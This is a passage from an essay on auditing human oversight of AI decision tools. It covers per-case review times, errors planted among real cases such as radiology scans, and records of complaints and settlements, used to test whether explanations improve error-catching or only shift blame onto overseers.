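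Short review times are more informative than long ones. If a careful check takes at least two minutes and most approvals take five seconds, overseers are not carefully checking most of the cases they approve. A long review doesn't show that the overseer checked carefully, because they may have been on the phone. Averages can mislead. If 99 approvals take one second each and another takes 20 minutes, the average is 13 seconds, which is not close to any of the actual times. A deployer should therefore record the time for each case and whether the overseer opened the explanation and the underlying evidence.

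### Planting errors

To learn how many errors overseers miss, a deployer needs cases with known answers, which it can plant among the real ones. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then shows the screener whether they spotted the threat. A hospital could mix old scans into the day's work, including some with AI findings that later proved wrong, and intercept the reports before they reached a patient's file.

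The hospital could then calculate F (wrong outputs accepted), and use old scans with correct findings to calculate H. If it showed the explanation in a random half of the cases, it could also test whether the explanation was usable at the normal pace of work. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate F to within ten percentage points. Detecting a fall in F from 60% to 50% would take about 390 planted errors in each half, so several hospitals might have to pool their results.

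The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones. If they are too obvious, overseers will seem better at catching errors than they are. Overseers who know about the test may also be more careful than usual, although a hospital that plants errors permanently would presumably welcome the extra care.

### Counting who answers for the errors

Testing the other half of the critics' claim requires records of complaints, disciplinary action, lawsuits and settlements from before and after a deployer introduced explanations. These have to be counted per missed error, since a hospital's total could rise simply because it handled more scans.

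A comparison over time is not enough either, because attitudes to AI may change in the same period. Suppose a hospital group introduces explanations at half of its sites. The share of missed errors that lead to action against the overseer rises from 10% to 18% at those sites and from 10% to 12% at the others. If the two groups of sites would otherwise have changed alike, the explanations would account for about six percentage points of the increase at the first group. If tests with planted errors showed that overseers were catching no more mistakes than before, that six-point rise would be a blame shift.

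Missed errors are hard to count because hospitals usually learn of one only when a patient gets worse or complains. An explanation in the file could also make errors easier to discover, which would distort the comparison. Independent experts could avoid this by re-reading a random sample of scans from every site without seeing the explanations.

Settlements are harder to trace. Insurers and hospitals in the United States must report malpractice payments on behalf of individual practitioners to a federal database, the National Practitioner Data Bank. Researchers would have to link those reports to hospital records to learn what the AI tool showed the physician. If a settlement names only the hospital, the physician may not appear in the database. Lawsuits also take years, so a study of explanations introduced today might have no settlements to count until the tool was obsolete.

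Researchers would also need to know which version of the tool was in use, since a software update could change its accuracy in the same month that explanations were added. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US government agencies keep a file on each AI system recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer more to agencies that audit their systems properly. Such a file would help researchers separate the effects of explanations from those of updates. It would also have to cover the overseers' performance, because an audit of the tool alone would not show whether anyone was checking it.

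Deployers have reasons not to keep such records. If a hospital records that its radiologists miss 80% of planted errors, patients could use that as evidence in lawsuits. The hospital might also be tempted to discipline the radiologists with the worst scores, even if the schedule caused their misses, and the audit would then add to the blame it was meant to measure. Airports can send a screener for more training after a poor result, but a hospital whose radiologists nearly all miss the same planted error should change the display, the workload or the tool.
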